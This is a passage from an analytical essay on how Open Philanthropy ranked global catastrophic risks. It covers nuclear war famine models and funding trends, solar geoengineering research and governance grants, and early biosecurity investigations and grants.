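There was also no obvious way for Open Philanthropy to reduce the risk from the most dangerous conflicts. The people its staff spoke to generally thought nuclear war was most likely in South Asia, where Pakistan had pledged to answer any Indian attack on its territory with a nuclear bomb. But universities and think tanks already ran many programmes on the region, and some funders saw little room for more. The United States and Russia held most of the world's roughly 16,300 weapons. Their stockpiles had been shrinking for decades, but poor relations between the two governments made another round of cuts look unlikely. Berger's short explanation was that the field was crowded, but the longer investigation also found that the uncrowded parts were hard to work in.

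The record of earlier philanthropy was a good argument for making nuclear war a priority. The Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur funded research that helped bring about the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. The programme eliminated 7,514 warheads, or about 15% of the US and Russian total when the act passed. Robichaud told Beckstead that nuclear issues were underfunded compared with other issues of great concern, and he believed that without philanthropy the programme would have come much later, if at all. He worked for one of the foundations that could claim credit, but Nunn-Lugar is still a clear example of a small private grant influencing a large public budget. The chance to do that was one of the things that attracted Open Philanthropy to biosecurity.

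### Could a regional war starve a billion people?

In 2013 the staff had not discussed how many people a nuclear war might kill far from the explosions. In 2015 they examined a claim that a war between India and Pakistan could threaten up to a billion people with starvation. Scientists had reached that figure through a chain of models. They assumed that 100 bombs, each about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would explode over cities, and estimated how much smoke the fires would send into the stratosphere, high enough to stay for years. They put the smoke into a climate model, in which the Earth's surface cooled by 1 to 2°C for five to ten years. They then used a crop model to estimate harvests in China and the American Midwest in the colder, darker weather.

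Physics Today's *From regional nuclear war to global food crisis* described results for China from a team led by Lili Xia, which assumed that the war produced 5 million tonnes of soot. One year after the war, production of maize, rice and wheat would be down by an average of 35%. After four years, grain production would still be 25% lower, even with more irrigation and fertiliser. The paper that Open Philanthropy's staff relied on estimated that the average person in China would consume over 10% fewer calories.

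The staff thought the weakest step in the argument was the last one, from smaller harvests to deaths. Most of the reasoning about it came from a few paragraphs of one paper, which argued that countries would hoard food, prices would rise and the poorest people would go without. Coefficient Giving gives three reasons why the staff guessed that fewer than a billion people would starve. First, China had large grain reserves, which the modellers themselves said would last until two years after the war. Second, the crop model did not seem to have been built for such an extreme situation, and it left out the pressure on farmers and governments to change how they produced food. Third, people could slaughter their livestock and eat the crops that now feed animals, and higher prices would encourage farmers to grow more.

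These doubts are reasonable, but the third depends on who can afford food. High prices encourage farmers to produce more, but they also make food unaffordable for the poor, which is how the scientists expected people to starve.

The staff said they had not vetted the analysis. They also had not vetted a 1979 US government estimate that an all-out war would kill 35% to 77% of Americans and 20% to 40% of Russians within 30 days. The two countries had about three times as many weapons then. The staff had not looked closely at whether such a war would cause a "nuclear winter", in which smoke blocks enough sunlight to disrupt farming around the world. They therefore scrutinized the smaller war more than the larger one, although they thought the larger one would be more destructive.

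Xia and other colleagues returned to the question in 2022 with a fuller model of the world's food supply. According to Globeistan's *Nuclear war between two nations could spark global famine*, they considered wars between India and Pakistan that would produce between 5 million and 47 million tonnes of soot. They also considered a war between the United States and Russia that would produce 150 million tonnes, and tested what would happen if people ate animal feed. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, gives their main results as more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Xia's team concluded that if a war produced more than 5 million tonnes of soot, livestock and fish could not make up for the lost crops in almost all countries.

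This counts against the staff's hope that livestock would cover the shortage, at least in a larger war. It does not show they were wrong to doubt the figure of a billion, because that figure came from a war with 5 million tonnes of soot and the new scenarios went up to nine times as much. Xia's team also assumed that international food trade would stop completely and that people would adapt only a little (see *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*). When Rivers and colleagues (2024) assumed instead that trade would continue and people would adapt quickly on a large scale, they found that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Jehn and colleagues (2025) then found that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade. How many people would starve depends heavily on how well governments would cooperate just after a nuclear war, which crop models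 cannot predict.

Scientists also disagree about the soot from the fires. A team led by Jon Reisner expects the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely than Xia's team does, which would make all the later effects milder. In 2021 Congress asked the US National Academies to assess the evidence, as Ross explained in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). The Academies' report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), left out radioactive fallout and still found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, from the fires to the food supply. It concluded that these uncertainties compound from one stage to the next and prevent precise estimates of the harm from any given war. It recommended that US agencies fund projects that compare different groups' models. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study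 on enviro effects*, the presenters called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

The staff were right to distrust a single large number, though they overlooked the dispute about soot. Their doubts probably had little effect on the ranking, since Berger had already placed nuclear weapons among the most harmful risks. The question of famine could have led them to a different kind of project, because better plans for feeding people would help after a volcanic eruption as well as a war. Open Philanthropy looked briefly at food security around the same time, but found no consensus on which projects were promising.

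### Did the funding last?

Nuclear war ranked low largely because other foundations were funding the work, so the case for that ranking would be weaker if they stopped. The largest of them, the MacArthur Foundation, later did. It spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020 on a programme to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. An outside evaluation in 2020 found that its grantees had done a significant amount to reduce the danger, but the evaluators could not see how the programme would reach its goals, which included an international agreement on weapons material by 2030. At the end of 2020 MacArthur decided to leave the field. It gave a final $30 million and scheduled its last payments for the end of 2023, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

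The exit hurt the field because it had few other funders. John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, told supporters that the center would lose its largest grant, $335,000 a year. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected experts to leave the field, perhaps for good. Toma led the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, and was urging donors to step in. But Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, put the gap at over $7 million, also after allowing for Longview.

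It is hard to say how far funding fell, because the published totals count different things.

| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $31 million a year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear security | GiveWell |
| 2014 | About $30 million a year | Several major US foundations | Coefficient Giving |
| 2014–2020 | About $47 million a year | All private philanthropy on nuclear issues in one database | Toma |
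| 2023 | About $10 million | MacArthur's final grants only | Toma |
| 2025–2027 | $10.2 million over two years | Initial pledges to one joint fund | Carnegie Corporation |
| January 2026 | $5.44 million | The joint fund's first 12 grants | Carnegie Corporation |

The rise from $30 million to $47 million does not show that the field grew, because Toma's figure comes from a database that includes public charities and community foundations as well as private foundations. The database, the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, is compiled by the research group Candid and Toma's association, the Peace and Security Funders Group. It may also count some money twice, since funders such as the Ploughshares Fund receive grants from other foundations and make grants of their own.

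Single-year figures from the same database are more useful for following the trend, but they vary widely. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question posed to forecasters, gives totals of $45.9 million for 2016, $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. A few large multi-year grants could explain much of the variation, and the 2021 total may have been incomplete. Even MacArthur's share is uncertain. Robichaud put it at $10 million a year in 2014, Toma at an average of $15 million, and Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* at around $20 million. MacArthur's own total of $100 million over six years works out at about $17 million a year.

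Most of the evidence for the years since MacArthur left comes from the remaining funders. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation, by then the largest, said that support for nuclear policy research had dwindled. It set up a joint fund with Longview, Founders Pledge and others, and promised up to $4 million of the initial $10.2 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). That left about $3 million a year from the other members together, whereas Toma had expected $10 million a year from Longview alone. The fund's budget is only part of the total, because its members also make grants outside it. The Carnegie Corporation's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) lists seven of its own. In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation (2026) announced another $8.2 million for twenty organisations, but eight of those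 grants came from the joint fund's call for proposals, so adding this to the fund's $10.2 million would count some of the money twice.

Nearly 500 applicants sought grants in the fund's first round, and 12 received them, according to the Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for promising proposals at more than $68 million, about twelve times what the fund awarded. Longview is raising money for this work, so it has an interest in showing unmet need, and promising proposals may not make the world safer. Still, a new donor in 2026 could easily find projects that nobody else was funding.

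Open Philanthropy's staff had therefore described the field of 2014 fairly well but had not asked how long it would stay that way, although they knew that two of the five largest funders had just left. The decline in funders had begun long before. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a former MacArthur vice president's count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and only 25 in 1994. Open Philanthropy was ready to put $30 million a year into a single cause, which could have doubled foundation spending on nuclear weapons issues and made the field much less dependent on MacArthur.

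Open Philanthropy might also have met the same frustrations as MacArthur, which left the field because it could not see a way to reach its goals. Rivalry between governments has since made arms control harder. New START has expired, and the United States and Russia are not negotiating a successor. MacArthur's exit left nuclear work much less crowded than Open Philanthropy had assumed, but it also gives some support to the staff's doubts about what a new funder could achieve.

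### Climate change

Open Philanthropy passed over general work on climate change for the same reason, and in that case foundation funding has since grown. The staff expected climate change to do enormous harm, and thought that unlikely but extreme warming accounted for a disproportionate share of it. But Open Philanthropy's *Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2013) estimated that American philanthropists already spent a few hundred million dollars a year on the problem, and the federal government about $8 billion. The ClimateWorks Foundation alone spent around $150 million in 2011, about five times what all the major foundations gave to nuclear security. Coefficient Giving explained that geoengineering was the only part of the field that looked both neglected and potentially crucial, so the staff studied it further. Foundation funding for limiting climate change grew from $900 million in 2015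 to more than $3 billion in 2021, according to *Climate Funding Surged Last Year Thanks to Pledges from Billionaires* (2022). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped* gives a total of $1.9 billion for 2020, which was 2% of all foundation giving.

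## Why was geoengineering a leading candidate, and why did it fade?

Open Philanthropy passed over climate change as a whole because the field was crowded, but in June 2014 Berger made one small part of it, geoengineering, his second choice among all the global catastrophic risks, after biosecurity. Fifteen months later Open Philanthropy described geoengineering as unlikely to be a priority, although the staff had not changed their ratings of the danger or of what a donor could do about it.

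Geoengineering means intervening in the climate on a large scale to limit global warming or its effects. One approach removes carbon dioxide from the air. Another, solar geoengineering, reflects some sunlight back into space. Most of the solar proposals the staff saw would do this by injecting sulfate particles into the stratosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C the following year. The staff concentrated on solar geoengineering because it would probably work faster and cost less than carbon removal, so a government might turn to it in an emergency. It also looked more dangerous. It would leave the carbon dioxide in place, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic, and it might weaken the Asian monsoon or damage the ozone layer. If people suddenly stopped injecting the particles, temperatures would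 rise much faster than they do under ordinary climate change.

The staff also believed that solar geoengineering received much less money than carbon removal, but their evidence for this was weak. GiveWell's write-up cited a US government audit that counted $83.5 million of federal funding for carbon removal in 2009 and 2010, and $949,000 for solar geoengineering. Most of the larger sum paid for conventional climate work that might also be relevant to geoengineering. The audit found that only about $1.9 million in total went to research that directly investigated a geoengineering approach. The staff acknowledged that they had not compared the two fields systematically.

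### The 2013 investigation

The staff spoke to several scholars in mid-2012, returned to the subject in spring 2013 and attended part of a Harvard summer school on geoengineering that August. Their write-up lists public notes from five conversations. Karnofsky had described about thirty conversations as normal for a medium-depth investigation, so this one fell well short unless the staff held many more without publishing notes.

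They put more work into finding out how much money the field received. Berger started with a list of publicly funded projects compiled by two Harvard researchers, Andy Parker and David Keith, and added American and philanthropic ones. In October 2013 he shared an estimate of about $10 million a year with an online group of researchers, along with a spreadsheet that anyone could correct (Berger 2013, *Global funding for geoengineering research*). Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, supplied three missing grants, including one in Norway worth about $1.2 million. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution for Science, whose group received money from Bill Gates, said that Gates's fund gave $1.3 million a year, not $1.5 million, and that only part of it paid for geoengineering research. Caldeira thought nobody had defined that term. Berger had counted half of one project's budget,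 and another researcher said that less than a tenth should count. Berger made the changes within four days.

The final total was about $11 million a year worldwide, roughly a third of it from a single German programme. Berger overcounted by including all of Gates's money, but he left out salaries and computers that universities paid for from general funds, and he entered three projects with unknown budgets as zero. The staff therefore thought the total was more likely too low than too high. It roughly agreed with Parker's estimate, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Andy Parker on May 20, 2013* (2013), that governments had committed $20 million to $25 million over several years. Parker had helped compile the list, however, so his estimate was not an independent check. Even if the true figure was twice as high, the world spent less on solar geoengineering than a few American foundations gave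 to nuclear security.

The field was so small that a new donor would have had trouble spending money in it. The staff knew of no non-profit raising funds to work systematically on the main questions. Parker told Berger that spending $10 million only on computer modelling would speed up the research without transforming it, but that spending it on bringing in new people, such as young African scholars, could change how scientists did the research.

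Some of the experts were unsure whether they wanted the field to grow. They worried that more attention would make risky interventions more likely, or make cutting emissions seem less important. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that the staff were "extremely wary" of entering any cause when some of the people who knew it best had such doubts. The staff paused the investigation without settling the matter.

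### Would more research do good or harm?

Karnofsky argued for research mainly because it might be decisive if warming turned out far worse than expected. GiveWell's *Governance of solar radiation management* (2015) put the chance of more than 6.4°C of warming by 2100 at around 10%. Cutting emissions could not cool the planet quickly in such an emergency, but reflecting sunlight might. Research could show governments how to do it, or show that it would cause more harm than the warming. Berger wrote that the staff did not want to encourage geoengineering, and that making its use either more or less likely could do great good, depending on what further work found.

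That argument assumes governments will act on what researchers find, but critics feared they would respond to the existence of a research field instead. As a field grows, it gains funders and supporters who may push governments to use the technology, whatever the evidence shows. Politicians who believe a cheap remedy is coming may also do less to cut emissions. Berger thought it relatively unlikely that research would weaken support for cutting emissions, and in 2015 the staff decided that the benefits of better governance outweighed the risk that research would lead to deployment. Both were judgment calls. The 2013 write-up had listed these dangers among its unanswered questions, along with how far policymakers would respond to better evidence.

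Karnofsky also had doubts about timing, because governments might not face a decision about geoengineering for decades. A grant in 2013 would matter only if it produced useful knowledge they would otherwise lack by then, and later researchers with better tools and more money might easily surpass the early work.

Seth Baum, whom the staff consulted about catastrophic risks that same month, questioned whether research could settle the dispute. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that the controversies were deep and perhaps intractable, because they often came from different world views rather than different readings of the science. Some people see geoengineering as clever, for example, while others see it as hubris. Baum suggested that a funder might pay for sociological research on geoengineering to help find a way forward. Berger replied that the staff agreed the disagreements were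 significant but had no fully developed theory of what a philanthropist should do about them. He thought an important part of the answer might be to increase the number of informed people in the field without trying to dictate solutions. That would suit a funder who was unsure whether geoengineering was a good idea, but it would not satisfy critics who objected to the field growing.

Work on governance, meaning the rules and institutions for deciding about research and use, partly avoided this problem. Berger had pointed out in 2014 that countries might want very different amounts of cooling, and that even a small country might be able to afford to act alone, which could lead to conflict. The 2015 study described four ways people could mishandle the technology: failing to use it when it would have helped, using it when they should not have, stopping it abruptly, or fighting over it. Even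 someone who opposes any use of solar geoengineering has reason to want a system that can prevent its use without a war.

### From second choice to low priority

Geoengineering was still a leading candidate in late 2014. According to Open Philanthropy's update that autumn, Lempel's main job was to investigate it and biosecurity in depth. In the public spreadsheet of March 2015, the staff placed geoengineering in the second rank of priorities. They rated the risk "medium-high", saw "possibly very strong opportunities" for a donor, and hoped to make a large grant to build up the field. They were less sure about hiring a specialist because, as Open Philanthropy explained that month, that person might have to create interest among researchers who weren't looking for money, and the staff did not know how wise that would be.

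The first grant, of $500,000, followed in July 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative* describes the recipient as a project that organised discussions of solar geoengineering, especially in developing countries, and took no position on it. Parker, who had advised Berger two years earlier, was the project's part-time director. The plan included seven meetings in six regions, among them the Caribbean, the Pacific Islands and South Asia. The project had little money left and did not expect its earlier funders to renew their support, so Open Philanthropy thought nobody else was likely to give it as much. The staff recognised that the meetings might build more support for the technology than it deserved, and that involvement in the subject might damage Open Philanthropy's reputation.

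By September the spreadsheet described geoengineering as "unlikely to be a priority in the near term", though the staff's ratings of the risk, the opportunities and the need for a specialist had not changed since March. In an update that month, Open Philanthropy explained why AI had risen but gave no separate reason for geoengineering's fall. The staff had spent a lot of time on a grant for AI research, which had convinced them that AI might need a full-time specialist, and they had not yet found a specialist for biosecurity. They chose to concentrate on those two causes. They also noted in the new spreadsheet that it was hard to see how geoengineering could lead directly to human extinction, which may have counted against it. But the unchanged ratings suggest that geoengineering faded because the staff gave their time to AI and biosecurity instead.

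Open Philanthropy kept funding the field anyway. In 2016 it paid for a meeting of academics who studied governance, and called the subject "not one of our primary focus areas" (Open Philanthropy, 2016). It then helped found a research programme at Harvard led by Keith and the economist Gernot Wagner. The other founders included Gates and the Hewlett and Sloan foundations (Open Philanthropy, 2017), so two of the foundations that had withdrawn from nuclear security were now supporting geoengineering. Another grant renewed support for Parker's project and helped start a fund for modelling the effects of solar geoengineering across the developing world (Open Philanthropy, *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative*, 2017). The project later became the Degrees Initiative and received the largest grant of all, for research in poorer countries (Open Philanthropy, *The Degrees Initiative*,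 2021). A later grant was for starting a governance organisation led by Shuchi Talati (Open Philanthropy, *American University*, 2022). Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"* also lists a grant to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative | $500,000 |
| May 2016 | Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment | $76,234 |
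| March 2017 | UCLA | $776,095 |
| April 2017 (date of announcement) | Harvard University | $2,500,000 over five years |
| September 2017 | Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative | $2,000,000 |
| November 2021 | Degrees Initiative | $7,000,000 over three years |
| September 2022 | American University | $200,000 |

These seven grants total about $13 million, and nearly three-quarters went to Parker's project under its two names. Open Philanthropy gave all but the first $500,000 after it had stopped treating geoengineering as a priority. Between the first grant and the last, its spending on geoengineering averaged less than $2 million a year, well below the $5 million minimum it had once expected to spend annually on a major cause. Once it was no longer a priority, geoengineering had no dedicated specialist or steady budget, but a good proposal could still win a large grant.

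### Who pays for the field now?

Geoengineering now attracts much more money than it did in 2013. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has a £56.8 million programme to study whether any method of cooling the climate could be feasible, safe and governable (ARIA, *Who decides?*, 2026). Stardust, a start-up, raised $60 million in October 2025 to test sun-reflecting technology. Hiar's *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (2026) reported that investors in such companies are betting that governments will eventually pay to use the companies' products. Neither sum is an annual figure, but each exceeds what Berger's survey found the whole world would spend on geoengineering in five years.

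Philanthropists have become more active too. Non-profits including the Simons Foundation and the Environmental Defense Fund have disclosed or announced funding for research or advocacy. The Giving Green Fund, which supports climate charities, planned a grant to Talati's organisation, now called the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), according to Giving Green's *Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering* (2025). In October 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy, a two-year-old non-profit, brought more than 250 people to Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research.

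This growth supports part of Karnofsky's doubt about timing, since much larger funders did arrive later. Critics who feared a slide towards deployment would also have predicted it, but it doesn't prove them right, because people had another reason to take an interest in the state of the climate. The United Nations now accepts that governments will not keep warming below 1.5°C, and the summit's chief organiser, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap News that existing climate efforts had failed.

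### Has the governance problem appeared?

The staff wrote in 2015 that no specific system governed research on solar geoengineering or its use. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, reviewed the field's political history from 2006 to 2024 and disputed the common description of it as ungoverned, calling its governance landscape "quite rich". Yet ARIA reported in November 2026 that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology, who would control it or on what terms. Both can be true, because a field may have many rules and debates about research even if no one is entitled to make the final decision.

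Berger's fear that a small country might act alone now looks less convincing. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported a Harvard finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. Rivalry among stronger players may be the larger problem. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argued that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind. The possible harm remains severe. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) counted rapid warming after geoengineering suddenly stops among its three kinds of global catastrophic risk, and the staff had also listed this danger.

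Researchers have begun to explore the decisions governments might face. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) sets out four scenarios for 2036. In one, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In another, one country accuses a rival of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the claim. ARIA funded three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. None of the three groups could agree on a framework for governing the injection of particles into the stratosphere. Players representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and the negotiators often overlooked the scientists.

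A role-play with 35 people cannot show what real governments would do, especially when the organisers gave each player aims and limits that reflected today's rivalries. But the results count against the assumption behind the 2013 case for research, that better evidence would lead to better decisions. Mark Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, concluded that "evidence alone will not resolve political disagreement", much as Baum had argued in 2013. Symes still wanted independent research and monitoring in many countries, so that governments could test one another's claims. The Degrees Initiative had been using Open Philanthropy's money to build some of that research capacity in poorer countries.

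## Why did biosecurity come first and remain a focus alongside AI?

Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first in March 2015 because its staff thought a pandemic, natural or engineered, was one of the most likely causes of a worldwide disaster, and because a small amount of private money might improve how governments spent billions. Most of the field's private funders had recently left, but it still had plenty of agencies, university centres and experienced officials, whereas geoengineering had few organisations that could use a large grant. Biosecurity remained a focus after AI took first place. Open Philanthropy had by then hired a biosecurity specialist, and later advances in AI gave it a new reason to worry about engineered diseases.

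### Billions from governments, little from foundations

When Open Philanthropy published its write-up on biosecurity in January 2014, its staff had found no systematic estimates of the size of any of the risks. They guessed that natural pandemics were the biggest threat at the time, and that new biotechnology could create bigger threats in the medium or long term. They treated biosecurity separately from ordinary global health because their concern was unlikely outbreaks that could harm the whole world, not the diseases that local health services deal with every year.

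The 1918 flu infected about a third of the world's people and killed about 50 million. A similar virus would now travel much faster, though modern medicine would probably reduce the harm. A bioterrorist attack looked less dangerous than a flu pandemic, partly because anthrax does not spread from person to person. Smallpox is contagious and few people are still immune to it, but the US government had a stockpile of vaccine, and one expert thought an outbreak could be controlled within months.

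The staff expected dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also cause great harm, to become a much larger risk. In 2001 Australian scientists accidentally discovered that a simple genetic change made mousepox, normally a mild virus, deadly to mice. Ten years later Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced a form of the H5N1 avian flu virus that could pass between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Research like this could in principle produce something far more harmful than any natural disease, and the staff expected that people would need less and less training to do it. They inferred this from the direction of the technology and had no measurement to support it.

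The funding figures were firmer. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, but only $478 million, less than 10%, went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. The rest also served other purposes, such as scientific research and general disaster planning. The Sloan Foundation had spent $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010 and then closed its programme, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field. The staff knew of only one foundation with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

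That comparison slightly understates private funding. The Gates Foundation supported some relevant work, and the Rockefeller Foundation had spent $21 million on disease surveillance networks between 2008 and 2011. With public money included, biosecurity also received hundreds of times as much funding as solar geoengineering. The staff could call biosecurity neglected only if private donors could do things that governments would not.

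Open Philanthropy did not yet have a strong sense of what biosecurity work it could support. It expected most of the work to be research and advocacy, and listed possible aims such as better disease surveillance, stricter oversight of dual-use research and faster vaccine production. It expected to find opportunities partly because a 2011 report by the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center had given the United States an F on five of seven criteria for readiness for a global biological crisis.

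### What the experts advised

Tom Inglesby ran the Center for Health Security, a think tank then attached to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. According to GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013), Inglesby told Berger to regard the probability of a biological attack or a flu pandemic as "indeterminate" rather than as a particular low number, because people had little idea how likely either was. By Inglesby's figures, H5N1 killed about half of the healthy people who caught it, compared with 1% to 2% for the 1918 flu.

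Inglesby also explained why the funders had left. In the 1990s, security donors saw biological threats as a health problem, while health donors saw them as a security problem. The anthrax letters of 2001 brought money and attention, but interest faded when no other prominent attack followed. The budgets of the federal agencies working on biosecurity had roughly halved in five years. Without foundation grants, researchers were losing the ability to do independent work that might inform the government.

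Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, gave an example of work that the government was badly placed to fund. GiveWell's *Conversation with Marc Lipsitch about biosecurity, January 29, 2014* (2014) summarises his case for an independent assessment of experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible. The US Department of Health and Human Services was the main funder of these experiments, and the same officials would probably have to fund any rigorous study of whether the experiments were worth the risk, a conflict of interest that a private donor did not have.

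Lipsitch was less encouraging about some of the staff's other ideas. He thought that even if scientists sampled birds for flu a hundred times better, they would probably not spot a dangerous strain in time to stop it. He saw more promise in surveillance of human disease, partly because hospitals and insurers already collected data that nobody combined. Research on a universal flu vaccine already attracted plenty of funding. Lipsitch also doubted whether anyone could deal with the dangers of synthetic biology before they became actual threats. This was a problem for Open Philanthropy, which expected those dangers to matter most.

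Gigi Gronvall, a colleague of Inglesby's, advised against concentrating on one kind of experiment, because similar alarms in the past had been short-lived. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, October 6, 2014* (2014), Gronvall criticised US policy for covering only a few pathogens, which the government already regulated thoroughly. Gronvall thought scientists whose work did not look dangerous were probably a bigger concern. Companies that made DNA to order had no duty to screen their customers. Gronvall saw no consensus among experts on what to do, but thought improving safety procedures would be easier than preventing dangerous research, and that foundations could best help by developing those procedures. Lipsitch wanted someone to establish first whether the most dangerous experiments should happen.

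These advisers worked in the field and had an interest in its funding. Inglesby's center, where Gronvall also worked, later received tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. An investigation that relies mainly on conversations has this weakness, though the staff could check the claim that foundations had left the field against published budgets and tax records.

### The reasons for ranking it first

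By March 2015 Open Philanthropy thought biological threats were more likely than any other risk on its list, except possibly AI, to cause a massive global disruption to civilisation. The staff still published no figure for that probability. They were "fairly convinced" that there were real opportunities to improve preparedness, and most of their explanation was about the kind of field biosecurity was.

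Biosecurity appealed partly because the same work could help against natural pandemics soon and engineered ones later. A system that produces vaccines quickly, for example, is useful against both. Visible short-term benefits might make the work easier to sustain, and they would partly solve a problem Berger had raised, that funders working on global catastrophic risks can seldom tell whether their grants have achieved anything. But a programme might also drift towards those benefits and away from its original purpose.

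Another attraction was the chance to influence public budgets. If a $300,000 grant led the government to make better use of 1% of the $478 million it spent each year on dedicated programmes, it would improve nearly $4.8 million of annual spending, about sixteen times the size of the grant. Most attempts to change policy fail, so the expected return is lower, but a donor in a field without a large public budget has no comparable opportunity.

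A funder could also work at the local, national, regional or global level, and could support governments, international bodies, non-profits or companies. The staff thought that so many options, with benefits on such different timescales, were hard to compare without a full-time specialist. This complexity counted towards biosecurity's ranking, although it does not make pandemics more dangerous, because Open Philanthropy was also deciding what to do next. Ranking first partly meant being the top priority for a hire.

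The Ebola outbreak in West Africa had just brought new attention to biosecurity. The staff could not predict whether this would greatly change funding, but said they would be surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising work. Inglesby's account of the years after the anthrax letters gave them some reason to expect the attention to fade.

### The first grants and the first specialist

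Good Ventures had already told the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense in mid-February 2015 that it intended to meet the panel's funding needs, and it later gave $300,000. The panel was a bipartisan group of former politicians and officials, led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former secretary of homeland security Tom Ridge. It was holding four meetings with experts and planned to recommend changes to US law and policy that October. According to Open Philanthropy, the panel expected to spend about $570,000 but had raised only about $125,000 by early February, and had postponed its third meeting. All its early money came from the biodefence industry.

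The staff hoped the panel would improve American policy. They also wanted to see how a varied group of experts would set priorities, because they did not think they knew enough to do it themselves. They recognised that the government might ignore the recommendations. The 2011 report with the F grades, which had encouraged them to look for opportunities, seemed to have changed little. The panel was also mainly concerned with defending the United States, so it was likely to give more weight than Open Philanthropy did to weapons such as anthrax, which cannot cause a pandemic.

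Hiring took longer, and Open Philanthropy was still looking for a specialist in September 2015. It eventually hired Jaime Yassif as its programme officer for biosecurity. In January 2017 it recommended its largest early grant, $16 million over three years, for Inglesby's center, which had moved to Johns Hopkins University. The grant averaged more than $5 million a year, above the minimum that Open Philanthropy had once expected to spend on an entire cause.

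Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) shows that much of the grant was meant to make the center more independent. The center relied heavily on government contracts, which took up senior staff's time and made it harder to criticise policy. About $1.5 million a year would let staff stop taking on less important projects, and another $1.3 million would replace money from the center's former home in Pittsburgh. Together these account for about half the grant, so $5.3 million a year was expected to raise the center's budget by only $2.7 million, to about $8 million.

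The center planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on general preparedness. Open Philanthropy accepted this split because many of the systems that contain a small outbreak, such as surveillance and medicine distribution, would also be needed in a catastrophe. It acknowledged that the center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, so the drift towards short-term work that the staff had worried about in 2015 was a real possibility.

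| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel | $300,000 | Meetings and a report on US biodefence |
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins center | $2,744,000 over three years | Training future leaders in biosecurity |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins center | $16,000,000 over three years | General support and work on catastrophic risks |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins center | $20,192,755 over three years | Renewed support |
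| 2023 | Johns Hopkins center | $10,000,000 over three years | Renewed support |

The four grants to the center total about $49 million. Yassif was still investigating biosecurity grants in June 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, and later became a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. For the 2019 renewal, Open Philanthropy named Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who still leads the programme, as the investigator.

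### Is the risk of extinction exaggerated?

Snyder-Beattie had already argued publicly that biosecurity work should address human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) accepted that advanced biological weapons might be unlikely to kill everyone. But because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, they calculated that reducing the risk of extinction could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, even on conservative estimates. Counting future generations also made Newberry's calculation for asteroids much more favourable.

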